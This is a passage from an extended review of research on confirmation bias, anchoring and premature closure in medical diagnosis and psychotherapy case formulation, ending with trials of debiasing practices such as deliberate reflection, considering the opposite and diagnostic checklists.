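Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, recorded what doctors asked and how they interpreted the answers. They gave 84 family physicians the case of a 60-year-old man whose chest has hurt on and off since he lifted a washing machine a week earlier. He thinks he has pulled a muscle. If asked, he reports that the pain comes on when he gardens, stops when he rests and is getting worse, and that his father had a heart attack at 65. These answers make it unsafe to ignore heart disease, though they don't prove that he has it.

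Of the 84 physicians, 47 diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of these sent the patient home with painkillers. Those 45 asked for less information than the others (16 items on average, compared with 20) and spent less time on the case (6.5 minutes, compared with 9). Only 37% asked for an electrocardiogram, compared with 82% of the others. They were more likely to press on the patient's chest, a check that could support a muscular cause.

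Yet all 84 had considered heart disease. They reached different conclusions partly because they interpreted the same answers differently. Kostopoulou and colleagues interviewed 52 of them afterwards. Among those who had learned that the pain was getting worse, nine of the ten who had allowed for a heart problem took this as a sign of one, compared with only two of the twelve who had settled on a muscular cause. One physician in the latter group said that a torn muscle "can get worse before it gets better". Lack of knowledge also contributed. Of the 40 physicians who asked whether the pain spread, only seven knew that pain in the right arm can come from the heart.

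These doctors searched less and explained away more of what they found, but the study can't show which came first. A doctor who has decided on a muscle strain has little reason to ask further, and one who reads each answer as consistent with a strain has no reason to doubt the diagnosis. The interviews also took place after the diagnosis, so the doctors may have been justifying it.

In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (2012), 102 physicians read information that favoured one of two diagnoses, then rated a series of neutral findings as they received them. Another 36 physicians provided a baseline by rating the same findings in random order, without a patient case. The physicians with a leading diagnosis rated the neutral findings as favouring it, especially when they believed in it strongly. Those with over ten years in practice distorted the findings less.

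### Psychiatrists and a case that looks like depression

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 75 psychiatrists from three hospitals and 75 medical students. Each participant read about Mr L, a 65-year-old retired accountant who arrives at hospital after a suspected overdose of sleeping pills. The next day he says that he is really a fun-loving person, but that for some time he has often been sad and close to tears. Participants then chose either severe depression or Alzheimer's disease as a preliminary diagnosis. As the researchers intended, almost everyone chose depression (97% of psychiatrists and 95% of students), although the correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's.

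Participants then saw twelve short summaries of further information. Six pointed to depression and six to Alzheimer's, and in pretests the two sets had seemed equally strong. Participants could ask for the full text behind as many summaries as they liked, one at a time. Together, the full texts gave strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression, so anyone who read enough of them had good reason to change a diagnosis of depression.

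The researchers called a search confirming if it included more items in favour of the participant's first diagnosis than against it, disconfirming if it included fewer, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Correct final diagnosis | Students | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 10 (13%) | 30% | 19 (25%) | 37% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 53% | 33 (44%) | 73% |
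| Disconfirming | 33 (44%) | 73% | 23 (31%) | 74% |

The odds of a correct diagnosis were about seven times as high after a disconfirming search as after a confirming one, and about three times as high after a balanced search as after a confirming one. These figures combine both groups and adjust for age, experience and the amount of information requested. For participants who requested six items or fewer, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 0.4 times those for participants who requested more. This result is closer to premature closure than the one about confirming searches, because it concerns when people stopped searching rather than which side they favoured.

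The 13% and 25% are less clear estimates of how common confirmation bias is. A search counted as confirming if it included even one more item for the diagnosis than against it, and someone choosing items at random would often do that. On average, the psychiatrists requested more items against their own diagnosis (4.6) than in favour of it (3.8). Some of the ten who searched in a confirming way may have had an extra item only because they requested an odd number. Less experienced psychiatrists searched this way more often. The students had even less experience, but slightly more of them reached the right diagnosis (64%, compared with 59% of the psychiatrists).

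Participants chose how to search, so we can't be sure that the type of search caused the difference in accuracy. Psychiatrists who already doubted that the patient had depression might have been more likely both to ask for the evidence on Alzheimer's and to believe it. The case's design also favored disconfirming searches, because almost everyone's first diagnosis was wrong. Mendel and colleagues point out that the same kind of search could lead a doctor to abandon a correct first diagnosis, so they recommend a balanced search.

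The final diagnosis affected which treatment Mr L would have received. Of the 44 psychiatrists who diagnosed Alzheimer's, 41 recommended a dementia drug, while none of the 31 who kept the diagnosis of depression did. All 31 recommended an antidepressant, but so did 34 of those who diagnosed Alzheimer's. Wrongly diagnosing depression would therefore mainly have meant that Mr L missed a treatment for dementia.

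### Questions clinicians write for themselves

Mendel and colleagues' participants only had to tick items on a sheet that laid out both diagnoses equally, but in a real interview the clinician has to think of the questions. *On the use of positive test strategies when diagnosing mental disorders* (van der Heijden, Cefo and colleagues, 2022) compared writing questions with choosing them. The abstract reports 83 participants, but the results cover 86, mostly psychologists and psychiatrists at various stages of training. The first case was a man with signs of antisocial personality disorder and substance use who wonders whether he has ADHD. The clinicians noted the diagnoses they thought most likely and wrote up to ten questions they would want answered.

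On average, the clinicians wrote 5.7 questions that would support their leading diagnosis if the patient said yes, and 2.1 that would count against it. The difference is very large (1.57 standard deviations). Supervisors, who averaged about 18 years of experience, favored supporting questions as much as trainees with about three years.

For a second patient, a teenager with suspected autism, the clinicians chose up to 15 questions from a list of 100. They picked 8.5 confirming questions and 5.5 disconfirming ones, and the difference fell to 0.91 standard deviations. The share of confirming questions hardly changed (61% when the clinicians wrote their own, 60% with the list), though Van der Heijden and colleagues find the smaller difference promising. Disconfirming questions rose from 23% to 40% by replacing neutral ones, such as a request to talk about primary school. Losing neutral questions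 may have a drawback, because an open question can bring up an explanation nobody had considered. The supervisors chose a smaller share of confirming questions from the list than the trainees did (52%, compared with 65%).

We can't attribute these changes to the list alone, because it always came with the second patient, who had different problems. The researchers also didn't measure whether the diagnoses were right, so the study can't show whether this style of questioning led to more errors.

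A confirming question isn't necessarily a poor one, either. In the earlier example of Dana, asking about days of high energy would count as confirming if the doctor suspected bipolar disorder and disconfirming if the doctor suspected depression. The question is equally informative in both cases, and the patient can always say no. Counting confirming and disconfirming questions doesn't measure how informative they are.

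Clinicians may also fail to respond to contrary evidence they did not ask for. Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues (2022), in *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*, gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists the case of an asylum seeker with headaches and intrusive memories. He had a criminal record, faced possible deportation and had never seen the neurologist his doctor recommended, all of which might suggest that he was faking. The experts then received five more pieces of information, including passing results on two tests for exaggerated symptoms. Their average suspicion stayed close to the middle of a 100-point scale throughout. Based on the first test's published error rates, someone who thought there was a 50% chance he was faking should have lowered that estimate to about 10% after that result alone.

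This looks like anchoring, but the measure of suspicion makes it hard to be sure. It averages how likely the expert thought faking was and how confident they were in that judgement, so an expert who became less suspicious but more confident could show no change. The patient had also passed both tests narrowly, so his results deserved less weight than a typical pass.

### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

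Martínez and Martínez criticized such experiments in response to a Spanish study in which a patient's suggestion of a serious illness influenced doctors' diagnoses. They accept that result but doubt that it shows anchoring, because the researchers hadn't recorded what the doctors suspected before hearing the suggestion. Al Essa and colleagues' experiment and Meyer and colleagues' trial also lack a record of doctors' initial suspicions.

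Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups. Half of the doctors would receive a suggested diagnosis, and half an irrelevant cue, such as hearing that this is their 47th patient today. Within each half, some doctors would write down their hypotheses before the cue and some after it. The researchers would also track which tests and questions each doctor chose. The irrelevant cue is the weakest part, because it is hard to see why the number 47 would draw a doctor towards diagnosing depression. Even if it had no effect, doctors might still anchor on relevant cues.

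Researchers could also separate anchoring from confirmation bias by asking doctors for a probability after each piece of evidence. Suppose Dana's doctor favours depression and puts the chance of bipolar disorder at 20%. On the earlier invented figures, that estimate should rise to 64% if she reports a period of high energy and fall to 8% if she says she has never had one. An anchored doctor would adjust too little in both directions, perhaps to 30% and 15%. A doctor with confirmation bias would also go up only to 30% in the first case, but might go down to 4% in the second, because the answer supports depression. Testing only the evidence against depression would therefore not distinguish the two doctors. Premature closure would need a separate measure, such as whether the doctor ends the interview before asking a question that could change the plan.

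By this test, the 2012 experiment with neutral findings points to confirmation bias, because adjusting too little can't explain why physicians saw support for their leading diagnosis in findings that favoured neither side. The mannequin trial is still ambiguous, but its random assignment gives the clearest evidence here that supplying a wrong diagnosis causes errors.

The experiments give weaker support to the idea that a wrong diagnosis makes clinicians stop searching. The students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment read a little faster, but the participants in Meyer and colleagues' experiment asked as many questions as before. The doctors who gathered less in the washing machine case, and the participants who requested few items about Mr L, had decided for themselves when to stop. Searching for confirmation also doesn't account for most of the errors about Mr L. Of the 75 psychiatrists,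 65 did not search in a confirming way, meaning that they requested at least as many items against depression as for it. About 24 of the 31 who got the diagnosis wrong were among these 65, and they kept the diagnosis of depression despite their search. Some had probably read too little of either kind, and others may have explained away what they read, as the family doctors did with the worsening chest pain.

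## How psychotherapists form, hold and revise a case formulation

Most of the clinicians in those experiments spent a few minutes on a case and never learned what happened next. A psychotherapist usually sees the same person every week for months, so a mistake made in the first session can become apparent by the fifth. This only helps if the therapist is looking for mistakes, which schools of therapy encourage in different ways.

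### The formulation as an experiment

Persons (2008), in *The Case Formulation Approach to Cognitive-Behavior Therapy*, presents treatment as a loop in which the therapist assesses the client, writes a formulation, plans and delivers treatment, and measures progress throughout. The method is part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Persons and Tompkins, in *Cognitive-Behavioral Case Formulation*, give an example that matches the first account of Dana's trouble. If a lack of pleasant activities is keeping a client depressed, adding some should lower her depression score. The therapist helps her add them, and she fills in a questionnaire at every session. If the score doesn't fall, the therapist changes the hypothesis or the intervention and tries again.

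The therapist starts with a list of all the client's problems, including those with work, money, housing and physical health. Clients usually want to talk about one or two things, so Persons and Tompkins suggest listening to those and then asking permission to survey the rest. They also send out questionnaires before the first interview, because otherwise the therapist may learn in its last five minutes about a heroin addiction that invalidates everything so far. A question about past high moods on such a form might have brought up Dana's ten days of high mood before anyone had a theory about her.

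Next the therapist picks an "anchoring diagnosis" (the term is unrelated to anchoring bias) and adapts the standard theory of that disorder to the client. They usually pick the diagnosis that accounts for most of the problems on the list, though Persons and Tompkins acknowledge that there is little research on how to choose. If Dana's therapist chose depression, the standard theory would lead them to focus on her gloomy thoughts and cancelled evenings, and give them little reason to ask about the spending.

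Their main case shows how the loop works when treatment stalls. Briana was 40, pregnant and unhappy with her partner, and she had become depressed again after stopping her antidepressants. The therapist found no sign of past high moods. The therapist's formulation was that self-criticism, perfectionism and poor assertiveness kept Briana from doing anything to improve her life. Briana's depression score was a severe 36 at the start. It had improved by session 17, but it was back up to 32 at session 40, and at session 50 she was no better than when she began. When Briana and the therapist reviewed the lack of progress, they agreed they were working on the right things and needed to work on them harder. At session 50 the therapist said she would stop treating Briana in a month unless Briana agreed to medication, couple therapy or both. Briana eventually tried both, and finished after 102 sessions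 with a score of 10, one point above the normal range.

The therapist did change the treatment in response to the scores, though slowly, but she hardly changed the formulation. She saw Briana's relapses as consistent with it and her reluctance to restart medication as another example of inaction. The therapist may have been right, but it is hard to think of anything Briana could have done that would have counted against the formulation. The formulation had also listed stopping the medication as a possible cause from early on, and a therapist who gave that more weight might have raised it before session 40. Briana was having three treatments by the time she recovered, so her recovery can't show which part of the formulation was correct.

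### Working it out with the client

Kuyken, Padesky and Dudley (2008), in *The Science and Practice of Case Conceptualization*, want therapists to make fewer inferences at the start. ("Case conceptualization" is another name for case formulation.) Their example is Beth, a 20-year-old who injures herself and has post-traumatic stress disorder and depression after years of sexual abuse. She and her therapist first describe her problems and agree on goals. Then they sketch a diagram of what triggers her memories and how cutting herself helps keep the problem going. They use her childhood only later, to explain why she was vulnerable and what strengths she has.

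Therapist and client build each version of the formulation together, a practice Kuyken and colleagues call collaborative empiricism. Kuyken and colleagues expect a client who helps to write the formulation to be more likely to catch the therapist's reasoning errors. This is plausible for facts about the client's own life, but they report no direct test of it. Persons and Tompkins observe that some clients expect a clinician to direct them, and so defer. Such clients may not correct much. A client can also correct only what seems relevant to her, and Dana doesn't think of her ten days as part of the problem.

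Beth improved quickly once therapy focused on her trauma symptoms. Kuyken and colleagues count this as support for the formulation, but a standard trauma treatment might have helped her anyway.

### Early impressions and rising confidence

Paul Meehl (1960), in *The Cognitive Activity of the Clinician*, reported on therapists who described the same patients repeatedly over 24 sessions by sorting a set of statements according to how well each one fitted. The descriptions had largely settled into their final form somewhere between the second and fourth sessions. This shows that the therapists formed their impressions early, but not that the impressions were wrong, since a therapist who understood a patient by the third session would have had no reason to change the description. Meehl also did not measure whether the therapists had stopped considering alternatives.

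In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Stuart Oskamp (1965) tested the accuracy of judgments about a case. He gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, the life story of a 29-year-old man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's attitudes and behaviour and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have produced a score of about 20%.

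| After instalment | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% | n/a |
| 2 | 23% | 39% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 28% | 46% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 28% | 53% | 8.1 |

By the end, the judges expected to have about half the answers right but had just over a quarter. The last column shows that they changed their minds a great deal without becoming more accurate, although people often cite this study as evidence that clinicians cling to first impressions. The life story probably contained little that could answer the questions, and a well-calibrated judge would have noticed this and remained unsure. Unlike a therapist, the judges couldn't ask the man anything or find out how well they were doing.

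Therapists seem to miss deterioration even when they can see how their clients are doing. Hannan and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, asked therapists to predict which of their clients would end treatment worse than they began it. Of 550 clients, 40 did. The therapists named three clients, one of whom got worse. The researchers also gave clients a questionnaire and used rules to flag those whose scores fell short of expected progress. The rules flagged all 40 clients who got worse, 85% of them by the third session.

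The comparison is a little unfair to the therapists. Only about 7% of clients got worse, so a therapist who predicted that nobody would was right about 93% of the time. The rules also had an advantage because they used the same questionnaire that defined deterioration. And a detection rate of 100% doesn't show how many clients the rules flagged by mistake, since a rule that flagged everyone would also detect every case. But if a therapist hardly ever expects deterioration, those predictions can't serve as a warning, however accurate they are overall.

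Hatfield and colleagues (2010), in *Do we know when our clients get worse*, studied whether therapists recognize that a client has worsened, rather than whether they can predict it. They checked the notes of clients whose scores had clearly worsened, and only about a fifth mentioned the change, although therapists tend to say they know when a client is worse. Some therapists may have noticed and not written it down.

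None of these studies measured premature closure directly. A therapist can be unsure why Dana is depressed and still be too hopeful about her progress. The results still matter for Persons's loop because the therapist is supposed to reconsider the formulation when the client fails to improve, and many therapists apparently won't notice that failure without a questionnaire. Trials have tested whether giving therapists the questionnaire scores helps.

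### How far therapists agree

Two therapists with the same client can reach different formulations, which suggests that therapists cannot simply read the causes of a problem from what a client tells them. *How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) covers 18 studies of agreement between therapists, which ranged from almost none to nearly complete. Cognitive therapists agreed more about overt difficulties than about the beliefs or mechanisms behind them.

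One of the 18 was a 1995 experiment by Persons, Mooney and Padesky, in which 46 clinicians worked from short extracts of therapy with two clients. The share of clinicians who identified a given problem ranged from 13% to 98% for the first client, and from 67% to 100% for the second. The clinicians also rated how relevant various underlying beliefs were to each case. Reliability for a single clinician's ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the ratings of five clinicians raised the range to 0.27 to 0.92.

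The higher figures can mislead because averaging cancels out individual quirks. If one clinician's reliability is 0.4, the standard formula gives about 0.77 for the average of five, although the five agree with each other no more than before. A client normally has one therapist, so the figure for a single clinician is the relevant one. Because averaging reduces these quirks, a team might still produce a steadier formulation than one person working alone.

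Experience helps somewhat. In two of the studies, more experienced therapists came closer to an expert's formulation. But in one of these, trainees were more likely than accredited therapists to identify the client's belief that she was unlovable.

Spencer (2024), in *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, extended the review to 32 studies and found a similar spread of agreement. Flinn and colleagues had found somewhat better agreement among psychodynamic therapists, who look for unconscious conflicts, than among cognitive ones. Spencer found the reverse. Agreement was best for simple frameworks such as the Five Ps, though only three studies tested those. The studies measured agreement in so many ways that neither ranking means much. Therapists may also agree more easily on a simple framework because two of them can both enter "break-up" as the precipitating event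 while disagreeing about why it mattered.

Kuyken and colleagues object that most such studies give therapists all the information at once and ask for a finished formulation, whereas real formulations develop over time. Spencer also cites the psychologist Gillian Butler, who argues that there is no single correct way to formulate a case, although a formulation can still be obviously wrong. Two therapists might each be right about a different part of Dana's trouble. Even so, the explanation a client hears first seems to depend a good deal on which therapist she sees.

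### Whether formulations help, and how often they change

Trials have mostly compared CBT based on an individual formulation with CBT that follows a standard manual. Persons and Tompkins, who favour formulation, summarise the results of formulation-based CBT as generally no different and occasionally a bit better. Kuyken and colleagues, who also favour it, say strong evidence of a benefit is "strikingly absent". The result that fits their view least well is from a 1992 trial in which Schulte and colleagues assigned 120 people with phobias to standard exposure treatment, a plan made for them individually, or a plan made for another patient. Standard treatment did best, and people did about as well on another patient's plan as on their own.

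The value of formulation is hard to show with phobias, because exposure works for most people whatever the details of their fear. Therapists following a manual also adapt it to the client, as Persons and Tompkins point out, so the two groups in these trials may have differed less than intended. The best results for individual plans come from an analysis of 57 single cases, which found that treatment worked better when the therapist had first examined what was triggering and rewarding the behaviour. Most of the clients were children or young adults with disruptive behaviour, and a therapist can often observe what triggers and rewards such behaviour.

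Spencer reviews mixed evidence on formulation in therapy for psychosis. In a trial for people at high risk of psychosis, about 55% of those in therapy received a formulation at some point. An analysis designed to allow for other differences between clients estimated that the formulation lowered their symptom scores by 23 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 44. Spencer's own analysis covered a trial with 74 people who had chosen not to take antipsychotic drugs. Those whose therapists had explained their problems in terms of their early life within the first four sessions seemed to benefit less from therapy, but the estimate was so imprecise that chance could easily account for it. She also surveyed 78 CBT experts from 12 countries about formulating voices and persecutory beliefs. At least four in five agreed on only eight essential elements, seven of which concerned what keeps the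 problem going now.

These trials compare having an individual formulation with having none or a different kind. They can't show whether staying open to revising a formulation helps the client, because they don't compare therapists who revise their formulations with those who don't.

There is also very little evidence on how often therapists revise their formulations, although textbooks call the formulation a living document. Only one of the 18 studies in Flinn and colleagues' review asked clinicians to formulate the same cases twice. After three months they agreed with themselves on 85% to 97% of items, but they had received no new information, so they had no reason to change. A useful study would collect dated versions of real formulations and record what the therapist had learned between them. Language models that draft formulations from session transcripts, such as those Ong, Arnaout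 and colleagues (2025) tested in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, might make such a study affordable.

### Therapies that make doubt part of the method

In the 1970s, four psychiatrists in Milan, Selvini Palazzoli, Boscolo, Cecchin and Prata, began treating families as a team, some of them watching from behind a one-way mirror. Their paper *Hypothesizing, Circularity, Neutrality* (1980) describes the method. Before the first session, the team used what they had learned on the telephone to invent a hypothesis, which had to include every member of the family. They judged it by whether it produced useful information, and dropped it if the answers didn't fit. With a divorced mother and her difficult 13-year-old son, they first supposed that the boy was trying to bring his father back. The answers to a few questions disproved that. They then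 guessed that the mother had met another man and the boy was jealous, and she had been seeing someone for some months.

The team tested a hypothesis by asking each person about the relationships between the others. With Dana's family, they might ask her mother what the sister would do with her evenings if Dana no longer needed a call. The answer might suggest that the calls matter to the sister too, which Dana might never have thought to mention. Cecchin later argued, in an article subtitled *An Invitation to Curiosity* (1987), that a therapist who has found a satisfying explanation should look for another and treat boredom in a session as a sign of having stopped looking.

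Colleagues watching from behind a mirror can notice what the therapist has missed, because they aren't running the conversation. But trials of family therapy test the whole treatment, so we can't use them to isolate what the hypothesising contributes. The method is also a limited safeguard against premature closure, because all of the team's hypotheses had to be about family relationships. The team could generate a dozen hypotheses about Dana without considering bipolar disorder.

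Harlene Anderson and Harold Goolishian named the "not-knowing" stance in *The Client Is the Expert* (1992). The therapist treats the client as the authority on her own experience, asks questions the therapist can't already answer, and stays close to the client's words. If Dana says she feels flat, the therapist asks what flat is like, and perhaps when she last felt the opposite. That question could bring up the ten days. But a therapist who only follows Dana's lead may never hear about them, and one who has learned about bipolar disorder has a reason to ask directly.

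Mentalization-based therapy, which Anthony Bateman and Peter Fonagy developed for borderline personality disorder, uses a similar stance within a more structured treatment. Mentalizing means understanding behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. People with the disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, can become certain under stress that they know what someone else is thinking, and the therapist tries to avoid the same certainty. If a client storms out and returns the next week, the therapist asks what happened instead of explaining it, goes back over the moment step by step, and admits to any part in causing it. In a 2009 trial by Bateman and Fonagy with 134 patients, suicide attempts and hospital admissions fell more with this therapy than with well-organised standard care. The patients also had group therapy and crisis plans, so the trial can't show how much the not-knowing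 stance contributed.

Rupture repair addresses strain in the working relationship between therapist and client. Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran distinguished clients who withdraw, for example by going quiet or agreeing too readily, from those who complain or attack. In either case the therapist points out the change, asks about it, takes some responsibility, and may change the plan. Suppose Dana goes quiet when her therapist suggests another outing. If the therapist asks why, she might admit that she has done everything on the list and felt nothing, but had been too polite to say so. That would be evidence against the first formulation.

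In a 1996 study of 30 depressed people in cognitive therapy, Louis Castonguay and colleagues found that clients whose therapists concentrated more on their distorted thoughts tended to do worse. When the researchers examined the sessions, they found that some therapists had responded to a strained relationship with the client by pressing the cognitive explanation harder. The strain may have caused both the pressing and the poor results, but this is probably the closest psychotherapy research has come to observing a therapist defend a formulation against a client.

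Repair also has the most direct evidence of any of these practices. In 2018, Eubanks, Muran and Safran combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 between repairing ruptures and better outcomes. But this may be because ruptures are easier to repair with clients who are easier to treat. When the same team combined six studies of training therapists in repair, they found no reliable improvement in clients' outcomes.

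### Error without an answer key

A sceptic could say that none of this concerns error. In Al Essa and colleagues' case, the researchers knew the right diagnosis, so they could tell that prostate cancer was wrong. Nobody can look up the true cause of Dana's low mood, so it may seem unfair to accuse her therapist of settling on the wrong cause too early. Persons and Tompkins partly support this view, since they care more about whether a formulation helps treatment than whether it is accurate.

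But premature closure is a failure to check, whether or not the conclusion is wrong. A therapist who hears about Dana's ten days and keeps the plan without considering what those days mean has closed too early, even if the plan turns out to suit her.

A formulation can also fail by predicting badly, and some predictions test it much better than others. Suppose the therapist is 70% sure that withdrawal is keeping Dana depressed, and plans eight weeks of activities. Dana has a 60% chance of clear improvement if the formulation is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong, because time and company help many people. These numbers, like the earlier ones about her, are invented. If she doesn't improve, the therapist's confidence should fall only to 61%. The chance that the formulation is right and she doesn't improve is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, the chance that it is wrong and she doesn't improve is 0.3 ×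 0.6 = 0.18, and 0.28 is 61% of the total. Lack of progress is a reason to look again, but it can't show by itself that the formulation is wrong. Briana's therapist could reasonably have kept the formulation after one bad month.

The therapist would learn more by testing a more specific prediction. Dana could keep a diary of her mood and social contact, and if withdrawal is the problem, her mood should be better on days when she sees people. Say the chance of finding this pattern is 80% if the formulation is right and 30% if it is wrong. If the pattern doesn't appear, the therapist's confidence in the formulation should fall from 70% to 40%, which is good reason to consider another explanation. Writing the prediction down first helps, because a therapist can make almost any diary fit the formulation afterwards.

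Sometimes two formulations predict the same diary entries, scores and response to treatment, so no therapist could show that one is mistaken. If they also lead to the same plan, Dana loses little when her therapist settles on one early.

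## Trials of practices meant to keep a diagnosis or formulation open

A therapist who writes down what Dana's diary should show before reading it is using a debiasing practice, a routine that helps keep a judgement open to correction. Researchers have tested several others, mostly by asking doctors or medical students to diagnose vignettes, written cases used in place of real patients. Each vignette has a known answer, so researchers can measure accuracy, but these experiments can't show whether a tired, busy doctor would use the practice. Psychotherapy researchers have tested one practice, outcome monitoring, with thousands of real clients, but they measured whether the clients got better, not whether the therapist's explanation was right.

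### Teaching about biases and slowing down

Courses on bias teach doctors how people reason, which mistakes are common and which situations provoke them. They draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. The aim is for doctors to recognise a risky moment, such as meeting a patient who arrives with a label, then switch to slow thinking and catch the error.

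Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, report that such courses have made doctors more aware of bias but have largely failed to improve their diagnoses. When researchers measured error rates, they found no change. One likely reason is that closing too early feels the same as knowing the answer. Even the experts in Zwaan and colleagues' experiment hardly agreed on which biases a written workup contained, and a trainee has what is probably a harder task, spotting a bias in their own thinking while talking to a patient.

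A simpler practice is telling doctors to slow down. Norman, Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments in which participants told to be systematic and thorough were no more accurate than those told to go as fast as they could. In another experiment they cite, correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones, though people may just take longer over cases they find hard. A severe time limit did increase novices' errors in one study, but a few extra minutes don't seem to help people who already have enough time.

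### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection gives the doctor specific steps to follow in the extra minutes. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, the doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and makes the same three lists for each.

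In Dana's case, low mood and poor sleep would support depression. The most useful entry would probably be "a period of high energy", listed as a missing finding under bipolar disorder. Writing it down might make the doctor realise that nobody had asked about one.

Researchers disagree about why reflection should work. *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* proposes that reflection brings in slow thinking, which corrects mistakes made by fast thinking. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* treats reflection as a way of learning, in which students who compare diseases side by side build better knowledge of each. Under the first explanation, reflection should help with the current case, while under the second, much of the benefit should come later, with similar patients.

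Two reviews of attempts to improve diagnostic reasoning ranked deliberate reflection among the most effective and consistent methods. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports that it had raised accuracy in internal medicine and general practice. In experiments with vignettes, it helped doctors with difficult cases but not with easy ones.

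Guided reflection doesn't always improve diagnosis, even in written cases. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had 186 fourth- and fifth-year students diagnose fictional cases from first impressions, with a short guided reflection or with a long one. Neither form of reflection improved accuracy. Students may not know enough to fill in the reflection lists usefully, because they can't notice that a finding is missing if they never learned to expect it.

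Researchers haven't yet shown that reflection improves diagnosis in ordinary clinics. Doctors are not good at telling which cases are difficult, so they can't reliably reserve reflection for those cases. A doctor who settled too early on depression as Dana's diagnosis would probably consider her case easy.

### Listing alternatives and considering the opposite

Listing alternatives is one part of deliberate reflection, and people can do it on its own. They can also consider the opposite, which means asking why their favoured explanation might be wrong. People can usually think of reasons for a view they hold, so this instruction is meant to bring to mind the reasons against it. In O'Brien's experiment on criminal investigation, participants who tried to falsify their first hypothesis showed less confirmation bias, but those who only generated other hypotheses did not.

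Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, tested the instruction on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch case in which someone attacked two children in a park and killed one. The police suspected a man with a known sexual interest in children. He confessed, and a court convicted him. Years later another man confessed, and DNA confirmed his guilt.

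The officers first read facts incriminating a man. Half of them named the likeliest suspect, and half reconstructed two possible scenarios. All then learned when the man had left work, which gave him at most seven minutes to find the children, commit the crime and flee. The researchers then told half of each group to list how the new evidence supported their first analysis, and the other half to list how it contradicted it. Finally, the officers rated the man's guilt from 0 to 100.

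| Average guilt rating of the innocent man | Listed support | Listed contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| First named a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| First reconstructed scenarios | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Neither instruction lowered the ratings. In the researchers' analysis, the statistical model with no effects had a probability of 75%, and the next best model had 12%.

Officers told to look for contradictions did propose more next steps that could prove them wrong, such as asking the man's colleagues whether he had left straight after clocking out. In a real investigation, this could matter more than the ratings because the answers would be new evidence. But the two coders agreed only modestly on which steps counted (a kappa of 0.36). The effect also disappeared when Lenz and colleagues kept only the 237 officers who had followed their instructions properly, even though it should have been clearest in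 that group.

The case may not have created enough bias to test the instruction well. In a pilot, 36 people who had read only the incriminating facts rated the man's guilt at 51 and an unknown person's at 41. There was also no group without instructions. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from a single sentence that tells people to prove themselves wrong.

Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. This is close to deliberate reflection, except that evidence in favour doesn't count. The procedure can favour a hypothesis nobody has investigated, because nobody has found anything against it.

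Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, describe a randomised trial with 50 intelligence analysts. The half trained in the procedure judged no more accurately than the others and reasoned less consistently. However, 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar grid unprompted, so the two groups differed less than planned. In a new experiment with 161 university staff and students, Dhami and colleagues found that the standard grid didn't reduce confirmation bias compared with plain text, but a grid with one row for each hypothesis, instead of one column, did. If that result holds up, the benefit may come from reading through one explanation at a time, as in deliberate reflection.

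### Checklists, time-outs and second opinions

A checklist is meant to remind doctors to question their own judgment. One of the shortest is TWED, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional influence. The doctor asks whether the patient could have anything that threatens life or limb, what else could explain the symptoms, whether there is enough evidence for the diagnosis, and whether tiredness or a busy ward is affecting the decision.

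In earlier classroom studies, students who used the TWED checklist came up with more relevant alternative diagnoses. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2019) examined its use in real practice. Eleven emergency doctors and fifteen medical students in Malaysia kept the checklist on their phones for three months, used it as they liked and then discussed it in groups. One doctor described a man who seemed to have an ordinary respiratory infection but was sitting in a wheelchair. The doctor asked "What else could this be?" and then asked the family about the wheelchair. They said that about two hours earlier he had suddenly become unable to walk.

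The story shows how a checklist might work, because the question led the doctor to a fact that wasn't in the history. But people in a discussion group tend to remember the times a tool helped, and Chew and colleagues didn't measure whether diagnoses became more accurate. The doctors also used the checklist unevenly, and they seldom asked the question about their own state, even though they thought it was the most useful.

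A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause for questions like these, perhaps before a patient goes home. The doctors in Malaysia did something similar, using all four questions at only one point, after the first history and examination. Their accounts suggest that a time-out at that point would be practical, but only a trial that checks the diagnoses could show that it prevents errors.

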